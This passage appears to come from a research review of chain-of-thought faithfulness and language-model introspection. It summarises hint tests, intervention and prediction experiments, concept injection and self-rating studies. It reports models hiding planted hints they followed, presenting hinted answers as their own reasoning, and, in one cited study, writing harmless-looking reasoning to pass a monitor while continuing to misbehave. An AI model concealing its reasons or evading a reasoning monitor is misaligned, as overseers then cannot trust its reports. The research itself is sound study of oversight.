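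This is one sum in one small model, and the explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, but it can still be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe such a case from the same research. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it would give 4.

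## What an incomplete explanation can still show

An explanation that leaves out a cause can still be informative. People use explanations to learn what caused an answer, to predict how the model will answer similar questions, and to see the steps the model needed to reach it. An explanation can be useful for some of these purposes even if it fails at another.

Suppose a model decides which patients need a scan. For one patient, it writes out a risk score of 11, with 4 points for age, 5 for blood pressure and 2 for smoking, and answers no because the cut-off is 12. The doctor had remarked that the patient seemed healthy. Without that remark, the model would have used a cut-off of 10 and answered yes. The explanation therefore omits one cause of the answer. But if the model can't add up the points without writing them down, the answer depended on the written steps. The explanation also lets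 a reader predict that the model would recommend a scan for a similar patient with 12 points, as long as the doctor made the same remark. If the doctor said nothing, a prediction based on the cut-off of 12 could be wrong for a patient with 11 points.

Hint tests check only whether an explanation mentions a cause the experimenter planted. It takes different experiments to test whether an explanation helps with prediction or contains steps the answer depended on.

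### The dispute over omission

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's answer without further checks. One reason is that a model processes many things in parallel and may reach an answer by several routes at once, for example by recalling that 12 × 12 is 144 while also working out the square root of 144. A chain of thought usually describes one route, step by step, and so can omit others that affected the answer. Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and estimate that 21.7% depend on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. In medicine, where they added manual checks, 14 of 35 papers did.

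Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, start from the same picture of parallel computation but argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, if any readable text has to leave out most of what a model computes. They repeated the hint test on three small models with three kinds of hint (a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata and black squares). For every combination of model and hint, when the model followed the hint, its chain of thought didn't mention it at least 80% of the time. They think researchers have read too much into figures like this.

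The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues ask a chain of thought to describe only the critical causes, not every internal computation, and they accept that an incomplete one can be informative. They acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. The two sides still disagree about whether a hint is one of the causes that an explanation has to include. In these experiments it seems to be, since the model gave a different answer without it. Even if the omission is called incompleteness, it is no less serious for someone who needs to know whether the answer came from the model or the hint.

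Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models could disclose the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept those that followed the hint. They then estimated the probability that at least one of k responses would mention it:

P(at least one mention in k) = 1 − C(n − m, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that followed the hint, m is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the probability was close to 0.9 at 16 responses for Gemma 3 4B, but it stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. When the hint was in the metadata or the black squares, extra responses made little difference for any of the three models.

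Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning involved the hint even when a single response was too short to include it, as they think was often the case. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses, independently each time, would also have a probability of about 0.9 of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses, and someone who read one response would still miss the hint 87% of the time. They answer that if disclosure were random, the probability should have risen in a similar way for all three hints. However, a very low rate of disclosure could also produce the flat results. If a model mentioned a hint in one response out of 1,000, the probability after 16 would be under 2%. The experiment does show that some models can describe the professor's influence, which matters for anyone trying to train them to do so.

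### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

Experimenters can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests in 2023. They cut a model's chain of thought short, corrupted it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same, it apparently didn't depend on the text that was removed or changed.

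Martin Tutek and colleagues added a test in 2025 that changes the model instead of the text. They train the model to unlearn one step of its reasoning, making it less likely to write that step, and then ask the question again without a chain of thought. A changed answer suggests the model was relying on the content of that step. The test works only when the model originally gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought.

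Zaman and Srivastava applied both tests to responses that a hint test would count as unfaithful because they followed a hint without mentioning it. The table shows how often the answer changed when the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The percentages combine results from two or three sets of questions per model. The table omits Llama 3 8B, which usually produced empty or garbled reasoning when the prompt contained a hint.

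| Model | Professor's opinion | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 38% | 16% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0.2% | 37% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 12% | 61% |

The unlearning test gave higher figures for Llama 3.2 3B. Unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 77% of the usable cases with the professor's opinion, 67% with metadata and 86% with black squares. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 27%, 24% and 46%.

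The written reasoning often mattered even when it omitted the hint, but how often varied widely. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer in only one of 659 cases where the hint was metadata. On one set of questions, Gemma changed its answer in none of the 239 cases where the hint was a professor's opinion or metadata. The language model that judged whether responses disclosed the hint found only 31% of the disclosures that a human reader found. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the analysis on responses that contained no words referring to the hint, and found the same pattern.

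These results don't address the complaint about omission, because both tests measure whether the reasoning affected the answer, not whether it described the causes. A model can choose the hinted option only because of the arguments in its chain of thought, even when nothing there shows that the hint prompted those arguments.

Another of Zaman and Srivastava's experiments suggests that this happens. They separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning by mixing prompts and chains of thought from runs with and without the hint:

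direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, hinted reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" means the chain of thought the model wrote when it saw the hint. Suppose the hinted answer normally has a 10% probability. If adding the hint to the prompt raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If instead giving the model the original prompt with the hinted reasoning raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points.

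The professor's opinion had a positive indirect effect on all three small models for every set of questions, although their chains of thought didn't mention the professor. This effect was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata, which state the answer outright, and smaller for black squares. Qwen3 32B was an exception, since its reasoning made the answer in the metadata less likely.

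The reasoning in these cases therefore helped to produce the answer and was not just added afterwards. That counts in its favour, but it is of limited use for judging what the model knows, because a reader doesn't learn from it that the model would have argued for a different answer if the professor had.

Intervention tests also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues point out that a chain of thought with a step deleted may be unlike anything the model would write. The model's answer might then change because the text is strange, even if the step was unimportant. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the missing step played no part, because a model with several routes to an answer can use another if the experimenter blocks the one it was using.

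Some newer work intervenes on activations rather than the text. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer questions both directly and after a chain of thought. They broke down the activations at the answer into features, as the Anthropic researchers did when they traced the sum 36 + 59, and found which features were active in both cases. Then they removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

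It fell substantially when the shared features were removed, but barely changed when the same number of randomly chosen unshared features were removed. However, the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the drop. When overlap was above the median, the drop was above its median 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Features that mattered to the answer also didn't always appear in the written reasoning. So even when a chain of thought leaves a model in much the same internal state as a direct answer, that similarity may not show what drives the answer.

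A large drop seems to be weaker evidence of a faithful chain of thought than Wang and colleagues take it to be. The shared features were nearly as influential as the most strongly active features in the direct run. Any two runs that end in the same answer might share influential features, including ones that represent the answer itself, whatever reasoning the chain of thought contained.

### Predicting the model's other answers

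An explanation might also be useful for predicting what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They asked each model to make a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign, and to explain it. An observer then predicted the model's answer to a related case that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. The observer made one prediction with the explanation and one without, and saw the original case and the model's answer to it both times.

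The observers were five language models, and the 7,000 pairs of cases came from existing data sets on health, business and ethics. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The observers predicted 71.2% of Qwen3 32B's answers correctly without its explanations and 81.4% with them. This is an improvement of 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, so the normalized gain is 35.6%. The gain would be zero if the explanations didn't help and negative if they made the predictions worse.

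All 18 models had a positive gain overall, from 11.0% for Qwen3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2 reached 34.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 28.4%. The very small models did worst, but larger commercial models weren't consistently better than smaller ones. A gain of 100% was impossible because models don't always give the same answer to the same case. Mayne and colleagues used repeated answers to calculate that a perfect observer could have achieved 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, so inconsistency explains only part of the gap between the measured gains and 100%.

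The gain depends on which model is the observer. Qwen3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. By the same formula, these are gains of about 34% and 23%. The explanations helped partly by correcting the observers' tendency to predict too often that the answer would change when the case did. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3 32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it.

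An explanation might correct this habit without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every family, but between 88% and 95% of it remained. It went from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma models. Most of what helped the observers must therefore have been a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. Only the remainder could reflect something that a model knows about itself.

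Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its utility, which is whether it helps someone achieve a goal. An explanation that helps people predict a model better has direct evidence of utility, but this shows less about its faithfulness, because people can predict a system well from a wrong account of how it works.

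Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after seeing it. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B, and between 5.8% and 8.8% for eight larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The term is a little strong, because some of these predictions might also have been wrong without the explanation.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Observers who relied on the stated principle wrongly predicted that the car would continue in the second case too.

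Explanations helped least with such dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. They made predictions about the dilemmas worse for several small models, including Gemma 3 12B, which had a gain of −30.4%. But the explanations did not seem to hide social bias in every task. When models guessed people's incomes, highly misleading explanations were no more common if the two cases differed in race, sex or age than if they didn't.

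The models' final explanations also helped observers more than their chains of thought did. Mayne and colleagues could compare the two only for the Qwen 3 models, whose chains of thought averaged 722 words and whose explanations averaged 135. They suggest that observers found the important factors more easily in the shorter text. Young, however, found that models acknowledged planted hints far more often in their reasoning than in their replies. The reasoning is therefore the better place to check whether something improper influenced an answer, while the reply may be better for predicting how the model will judge the next case.

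Mayne, Kang and colleagues present their test as a replacement for hint tests, which they say no longer work on the newest models. Redwood Research's results contradict that claim. The two tests also measure different things. In the predictive test, the related cases change facts about the patient or the employee but never add or remove a user's opinion. A model that always went along with its user's opinion without saying so could still get a high score, like the model in the scan example.

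### Reasoning that the model has to write out

Sometimes a model can't avoid revealing what it is doing. It runs once through its layers to produce each token, which limits how much it can work out before it writes something. If following a hint takes more computation than one pass allows, the model has to do some of the work in its chain of thought, where people can read it. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and supported it with experiments on Google's Gemini models.

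Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the main experiment on eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer, and added hints that pointed to wrong answers. A simple hint stated the answer in metadata. A complex hint gave a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, counting from zero. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C.

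All eleven models chose the option suggested by a simple hint more often than they chose it without a hint. To measure concealment, Dhoot and colleagues took the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same option without a hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models and 5 points in GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but nearly always showed the calculation.

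Qwen3.5-122B was the clearest exception, at 17 points, but it received a different kind of complex hint from the others. Switching from simple to complex hints made little or no difference for three open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, since two of them had hardly concealed anything to begin with.

The drop may occur because a model can't decode the hint silently, or because it decodes the hint in writing and is then less likely to follow it. Dhoot and colleagues say that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The hints probably weren't too hard, because almost every model could decode almost all of them when it was asked to and allowed to write out its reasoning.

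They then measured how much each model relied on writing out its reasoning. On five kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty, they recorded how far a model's accuracy fell when it had to answer at once instead of using a chain of thought. The results depended heavily on the model. Most models needed to write out multiplications of large numbers. GPT-5.5 lost between 44 and 56 points of accuracy when it couldn't, but Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12. Most models could solve short logic puzzles at once, but GPT-OSS-120B needed to write out its reasoning. To rely on this effect, a developer would have to test each model on each kind of task, and repeat the tests as models improve. Mayne and colleagues expect future models to do more of their reasoning without writing, which would leave fewer tasks on which they have to disclose it.

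Models often disclosed these hints even when they had no need to. No model followed the hint without showing the work more than 30% of the time on any puzzle, including puzzles it could solve without writing anything. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that post-training has made writing out the work a habit.

That habit doesn't seem to extend to hints that state the answer and so need no computation. GPT-5.5 often followed these without mentioning them. The difference may come partly from the scoring. For a puzzle, the judge looked for the calculation in the chain of thought, but for a simple hint it looked for a reference to the answer the model had been given. A model that usually writes out its arithmetic would do well by the first standard even if it were no more likely to disclose where its answer came from.

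Dhoot and colleagues also warn that unforced disclosure could disappear if developers train models against a monitor that reads their reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues had already seen something similar in 2025, when they rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to misbehave.

Ordinary post-training can also change how much a model discloses. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. After training on example responses, the model concealed 43% of the hints it followed, allowing for chance. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed fewer hints but concealed 57% of them. The earlier version often worked out the right answer, noticed that the metadata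 gave a different one and said that it would go with the metadata. After the later stage, the model tended to find an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. This is one model family, but the result suggests that a model can become less likely to follow hints and also less likely to disclose the ones it follows.

The finding about necessary reasoning is encouraging for people who monitor models for complicated misbehaviour, but it helps less with finding out what a model knows. A model can recall who makes the Volvo B58, or copy the maker's name from a user's message, in a single run through its layers. Neither requires written reasoning, so the model's explanation may not reveal which one happened.

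## Whether a model has access to the states it reports

When a model names Volvo as the maker of a bus, a user could ask whether it remembered the fact or took the name from the question, but the reply is useful only if the model can tell which it did. Introspection means learning about one's own current states from the inside, as people know they are hungry without watching how they behave. Privileged access means having access to one's own states that an outside observer doesn't have, even with the same visible evidence. People have privileged access to their own hunger because others have to infer it from what they say and do.

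A model can report correctly on itself without access to the state it reports. It may describe itself as a language model because developers trained it to, or base an answer about its own preferences on what most people prefer. It can also use its own earlier text, which anyone else could read. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described how it had added two numbers, it was probably repeating a method from its training text.

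### Reports that an outsider could match

A model that correctly reports its own sampling temperature, which is an internal setting, may not be introspecting. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Siyuan Song and colleagues varied the sentence. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, and one told to write a "factual" sentence generally reported a low one. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well.

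Temperature does help to cause such a report, because a high setting makes the text stranger and the model then reads that text. In principle, the model could do better than an outside reader, because its earlier activations contain information about which tokens were likely, and it could use this to detect that the software kept choosing unlikely ones. The experiment produced no evidence that it did.

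Aoki and colleagues propose a strict standard. A model has privileged access to a quantity only if the model can reliably recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, and someone who knows only the model's input and output can't.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied a similar standard to an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt, such as a prompt claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The experimenters used the activations to measure how strongly the model favoured each city, and sorted the results into three groups. After seeing 30 examples, the model had to assign a new case to a group. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this from the model's initial numbers for "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The classifier never saw the false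 claim. For Llama 3 70B, the classifier was right 50% of the time about the strength of the known answer and 55% about the strength of the false one, compared with 46% and 54% for the model itself.

The classifier learned from up to 450 examples, so its success doesn't show how the model reached its answers. But since a classifier can do the task from two place names, the task doesn't test whether a model can observe a conflict between its memory and its prompt.

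### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of that behaviour. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The experimenters asked what the second character of its output would be, so the right answer was "u". The model had to reply immediately, without a chain of thought.

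Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, with 49.4% accuracy compared with 36.6%. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

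In a second experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training also changed how it answered other prompts, but included no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

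Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Before writing anything, a model would compute the answer it would give, such as "Fuji", and then pick out the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. This kind of access is also limited, because simulating an answer reveals what the model would say but not why it would say it.

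The most relevant exception is a test of sycophancy, in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. Llama's self-predictions were therefore informative, but the same information could be obtained from GPT-4o.

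GPT-4o also differs from Llama in many ways, and a model more like Llama might have predicted it better in the other tasks too. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for similarity between models. It compares models' answers to questions about language, such as whether a sentence is acceptable, with the probabilities they assign to the text. If a model's answers agree with its own probabilities on 90% of sentences, but agree equally well with those of a very similar model, the answers may reflect only what both models know about the language rather than self-knowledge. The paper found no special link between models' answers and their own probabilities after controlling for similarity.

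These models had no training in self-prediction, while those in *Looking Inward* needed that training to do better than guessing. The two results are consistent if models have little access of this kind by default but can acquire some through training for short answers.

### Trained self-report

Predicting an answer is easier than saying what produced it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested the harder task by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. Each decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

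score = weight₁ × attribute₁ + … + weight₅ × attribute₅

The models learned from 50 choices by each decision-maker and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model was using. They also asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, in separate conversations so that it couldn't look back at those choices. The table gives the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 would be a perfect match.

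| Model's training and task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| No training, reporting on the trained models' preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained on accurate reports about other decision-makers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reporting existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reporting existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

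The first row rules out common sense as an explanation for the second, and the last two show that training improved reports about preferences the experimenters had not instilled. Squaring the correlations shows that the reports accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the weights after training on choices and just over half after training on reports.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on choices may have given the models a tendency to describe their preferences correctly, as a person might repeat "I like high ceilings" without examining any decision. Singh and colleagues raise the same objection and add that an observer who can collect enough of a model's choices can estimate the weights behind them, which is how Plunkett and colleagues checked the reports. The models' advantage over someone who sees one conversation therefore disappears if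 that person can run an experiment.

A model can follow a preference reliably but describe it badly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the source of Qwen3 32B's reports about its preferences. Early in training, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in the same training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never practised reporting. The 4B and 8B models also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

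Removing parts of the training layer by layer suggested that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues think the information must be available early enough for later layers to turn it into words. In support of this, a 14B model gave markedly better reports when they restricted its training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

They also estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity, where 1 means identical patterns, was 0.34 for 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 for 32 that did not. This is some evidence that accurate reports draw on the same information as the choices. But all the accurate models started from the late version of Qwen3 32B and all the inaccurate ones from the early version, so the longer training might have raised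 the similarity for another reason.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trains models to report internal states that the text doesn't reveal but that anyone with the software's records can check. For example, some models process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. One question is which expert a certain layer ranked highest for the word "cat". For one of the models, a random guess would be right 1 time in 256. Geiping argues that models can't normally answer such questions because training never exposes them to their internal states, and reports that they can learn to answer them without losing other abilities. He calls this ability proprioception, after the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection. The work shows that a model can learn to report an internal fact, but there is no comparable record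 for checking a model's report about why it believed a user.

### Injected concepts

An experimenter can also create the state that the model has to report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models using concept injection. Lindsey found the pattern of activations for a word by recording the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word and subtracting the average for other words. In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activations while it processed the question and replied.

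Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the description of the state is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state and would change if the state did.
- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about the state before putting it into words, and doesn't just have an urge to say the injected word.

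Claude Opus 4.1 met the test's conditions on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It had to say that it detected something before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The fourth criterion has only indirect support. An urge to say "ocean" doesn't by itself lead to "yes, I detect a thought", which suggests an intermediate representation, but Lindsey did not identify it.

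A correctly named concept is strong evidence of an injection because the model raised no false alarms. If every failure were a denial, a denial would be only weak evidence against an injection, lowering its probability from 50% to 44%. In some failures, the model denied any injection even though its wording clearly reflected the concept.

Lindsey also made the model's reply begin with an out-of-place word, "bread". The model later called the word an accident. But when Lindsey added the pattern for bread to the model's activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its account therefore drew on its earlier internal state, as grounding requires, although it was wrong about who had chosen the word.

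Singh and colleagues doubt that these experiments show awareness of tampering, because a model might only detect that something is unusual. They repeated the main test on open models and added a condition that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, but they often classed the prompt-only cases as injections too. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when they were given a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt. Singh and colleagues could not run the injections on Claude, whose reports might be more specific.

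*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), traces part of the process. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, and asked the model where the injection was. The text was the same every time. Three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families found the right token in 54%, 44% and 66% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing among the tokens. Selection raised these figures, because Zou and colleagues had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. The Llama model also reported an injection in 37% of the cases without one.

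Attention works through many units called heads, and two small groups of them affected these reports. "Gate" heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and "router" heads in a later layer helped select the token. When Zou and colleagues reset the gate heads to their normal state, the model reported fewer injections even if the router heads still carried the location. So a model can deny a change while it has information about where the change occurred.

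Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change, bypasses the visible text and does more than translate the change into words. The two groups disagree partly about what "introspective access" means. The prompt manipulation shows that models can't reliably identify where an unusual state came from. The result is weaker evidence against access to the state itself, because a prompt about an obsession also changes the model's activations.

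Singh and colleagues also require a second-order process, in which one internal state represents another. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could be highly reliable without monitoring anything in this sense. Self-simulation also fails this requirement, because it only computes an answer and reads off a property of that answer.

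This requirement seems too strict for judging how good a report is as evidence. A crude alarm is good evidence of a fire if it rings only when there is one. But even if a model reports an injected thought only when there is one, that doesn't support anything else it says about itself, and Lindsey warns that the model may invent its descriptions of how the thought feels.

Reading a state is also different from controlling it. Aoki and colleagues had four open models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times and try to raise a score. They didn't tell the models that the score came from a probe on their activations. Because the wording was fixed, the models could raise the score only by changing those activations. The effects were small and inconsistent, and in one set of results the probe's output rose even when the scores given to the models were random.

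### Ratings that depend on the question

Researchers sometimes ask models to rate their own states with a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. After each reply in 100 conversations, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was. They then removed the question and let the conversation continue.

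The probe's reading at the start of the rating differed from its reading at the start of the next ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply had an equally large effect on the reading. Among the cases with a clear positive association, the probe's reading explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings when taken before the question and 13.6% when taken after it. The ratings weren't specific either. The rating was more closely related to the probe for that state than to the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

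Later tokens don't change the activations at earlier ones, so the question can't have erased the earlier state. The model could have used those earlier activations for its rating but mostly didn't. Some of the shift may come from the probes, which Martorell and Bianchi trained on whole responses and then applied to a single token just before a number. But they found that pushing the activations along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings depend on something internal.

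Wording can also change a model's rating of its own state when the task stays the same. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a form that rejected every submission. With each action, the models had to rate their distress from 1 to 7. One tool was described as resetting their "internal processing state" but did nothing. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool that only checked the system's status had a smaller effect in all four models.

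The description told models to use the reset tool when they noticed strain, so some of the drop might have happened anyway, because high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones. But ratings were also lower over whole sessions with the reset tool than with the status tool. Szeider accepts that the description may have changed a real internal state, which the models then reported correctly. Even then, the ratings would be a poor guide to how the task was going.

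### Comparison with human reports

People also misreport the causes of their choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. This closely resembles how language models show selection bias but don't mention it in their explanations.

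Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to predict how people in such experiments would be affected. The outsiders' predictions resembled the participants' own explanations, which suggested that both groups relied on common beliefs about why people act as they do. Comparing a model's self-report with another model's judgement follows the same logic.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the value of a verbal report depends on what one asks and when. People can usually report what they are attending to while they do a task or immediately afterwards. Their reports become less reliable when they have to explain their reasons or describe something they never attended to, because they then infer the answer. Thinking aloud may slow people down but should not change the course of their thinking. Human reports can be quite accurate under good conditions. Plunkett and colleagues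 cite a correlation of about 0.80 between the weights people reported and those they used, which was the highest they knew of and only slightly above the correlation for the trained models.

A model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so the chain of thought meets the condition on timing. But the written reasoning can affect the answer, so it doesn't meet the condition that reporting leave the process unchanged. The model also can't report anything during a single pass through its layers, where much of the computation takes place.

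Asking a model afterwards why it chose option B is the kind of question that Ericsson and Simon distrusted. Models also have no clear counterpart to what a person attends to. A model can access the visible conversation and its own activations at earlier tokens, but Lindsey's results show that it often fails to report what those activations contain. Researchers can, however, check more directly than with a person whether asking changes the model's state, by continuing the same conversation with and without the question, as Martorell and Bianchi did.

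## Measuring probabilities and choices instead of asking

Premise 5 of the argument is that measurements avoid the faults of a model's answers if they do not rely on the model's statements being true. Some of these measurements do not require access to activations. An experimenter can compare the probabilities a model gives to different texts, or offer it a choice that it can make well only if it has some sense of what it knows.

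### Asking about grammar and measuring it

Suppose a linguist wants to find out whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. She can ask it whether "Every child have studied" is a good sentence. Or she can skip the question and check whether the model gives that sentence a lower probability than "Every child has studied". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

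P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting models with measuring their probabilities on four tasks. They used six models that are now old: three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series and three Flan-T5 models with at most 3 billion parameters.

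| Task | What the direct method measures | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | Which word is most likely to come next? |
| Choose the plausible word | Probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of these two words is more likely to come next? |
| Judge one sentence | Probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" | Is this a good sentence of English? |
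| Compare two sentences | The same two probabilities | Which of these is the better sentence? |

Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words best when the prompt told it to do so. Questions worked better when they showed both sentences together than when they showed only one, at least for models that did better than chance. The further a task was from predicting the next word, the less the models' answers agreed with the direct measurements.

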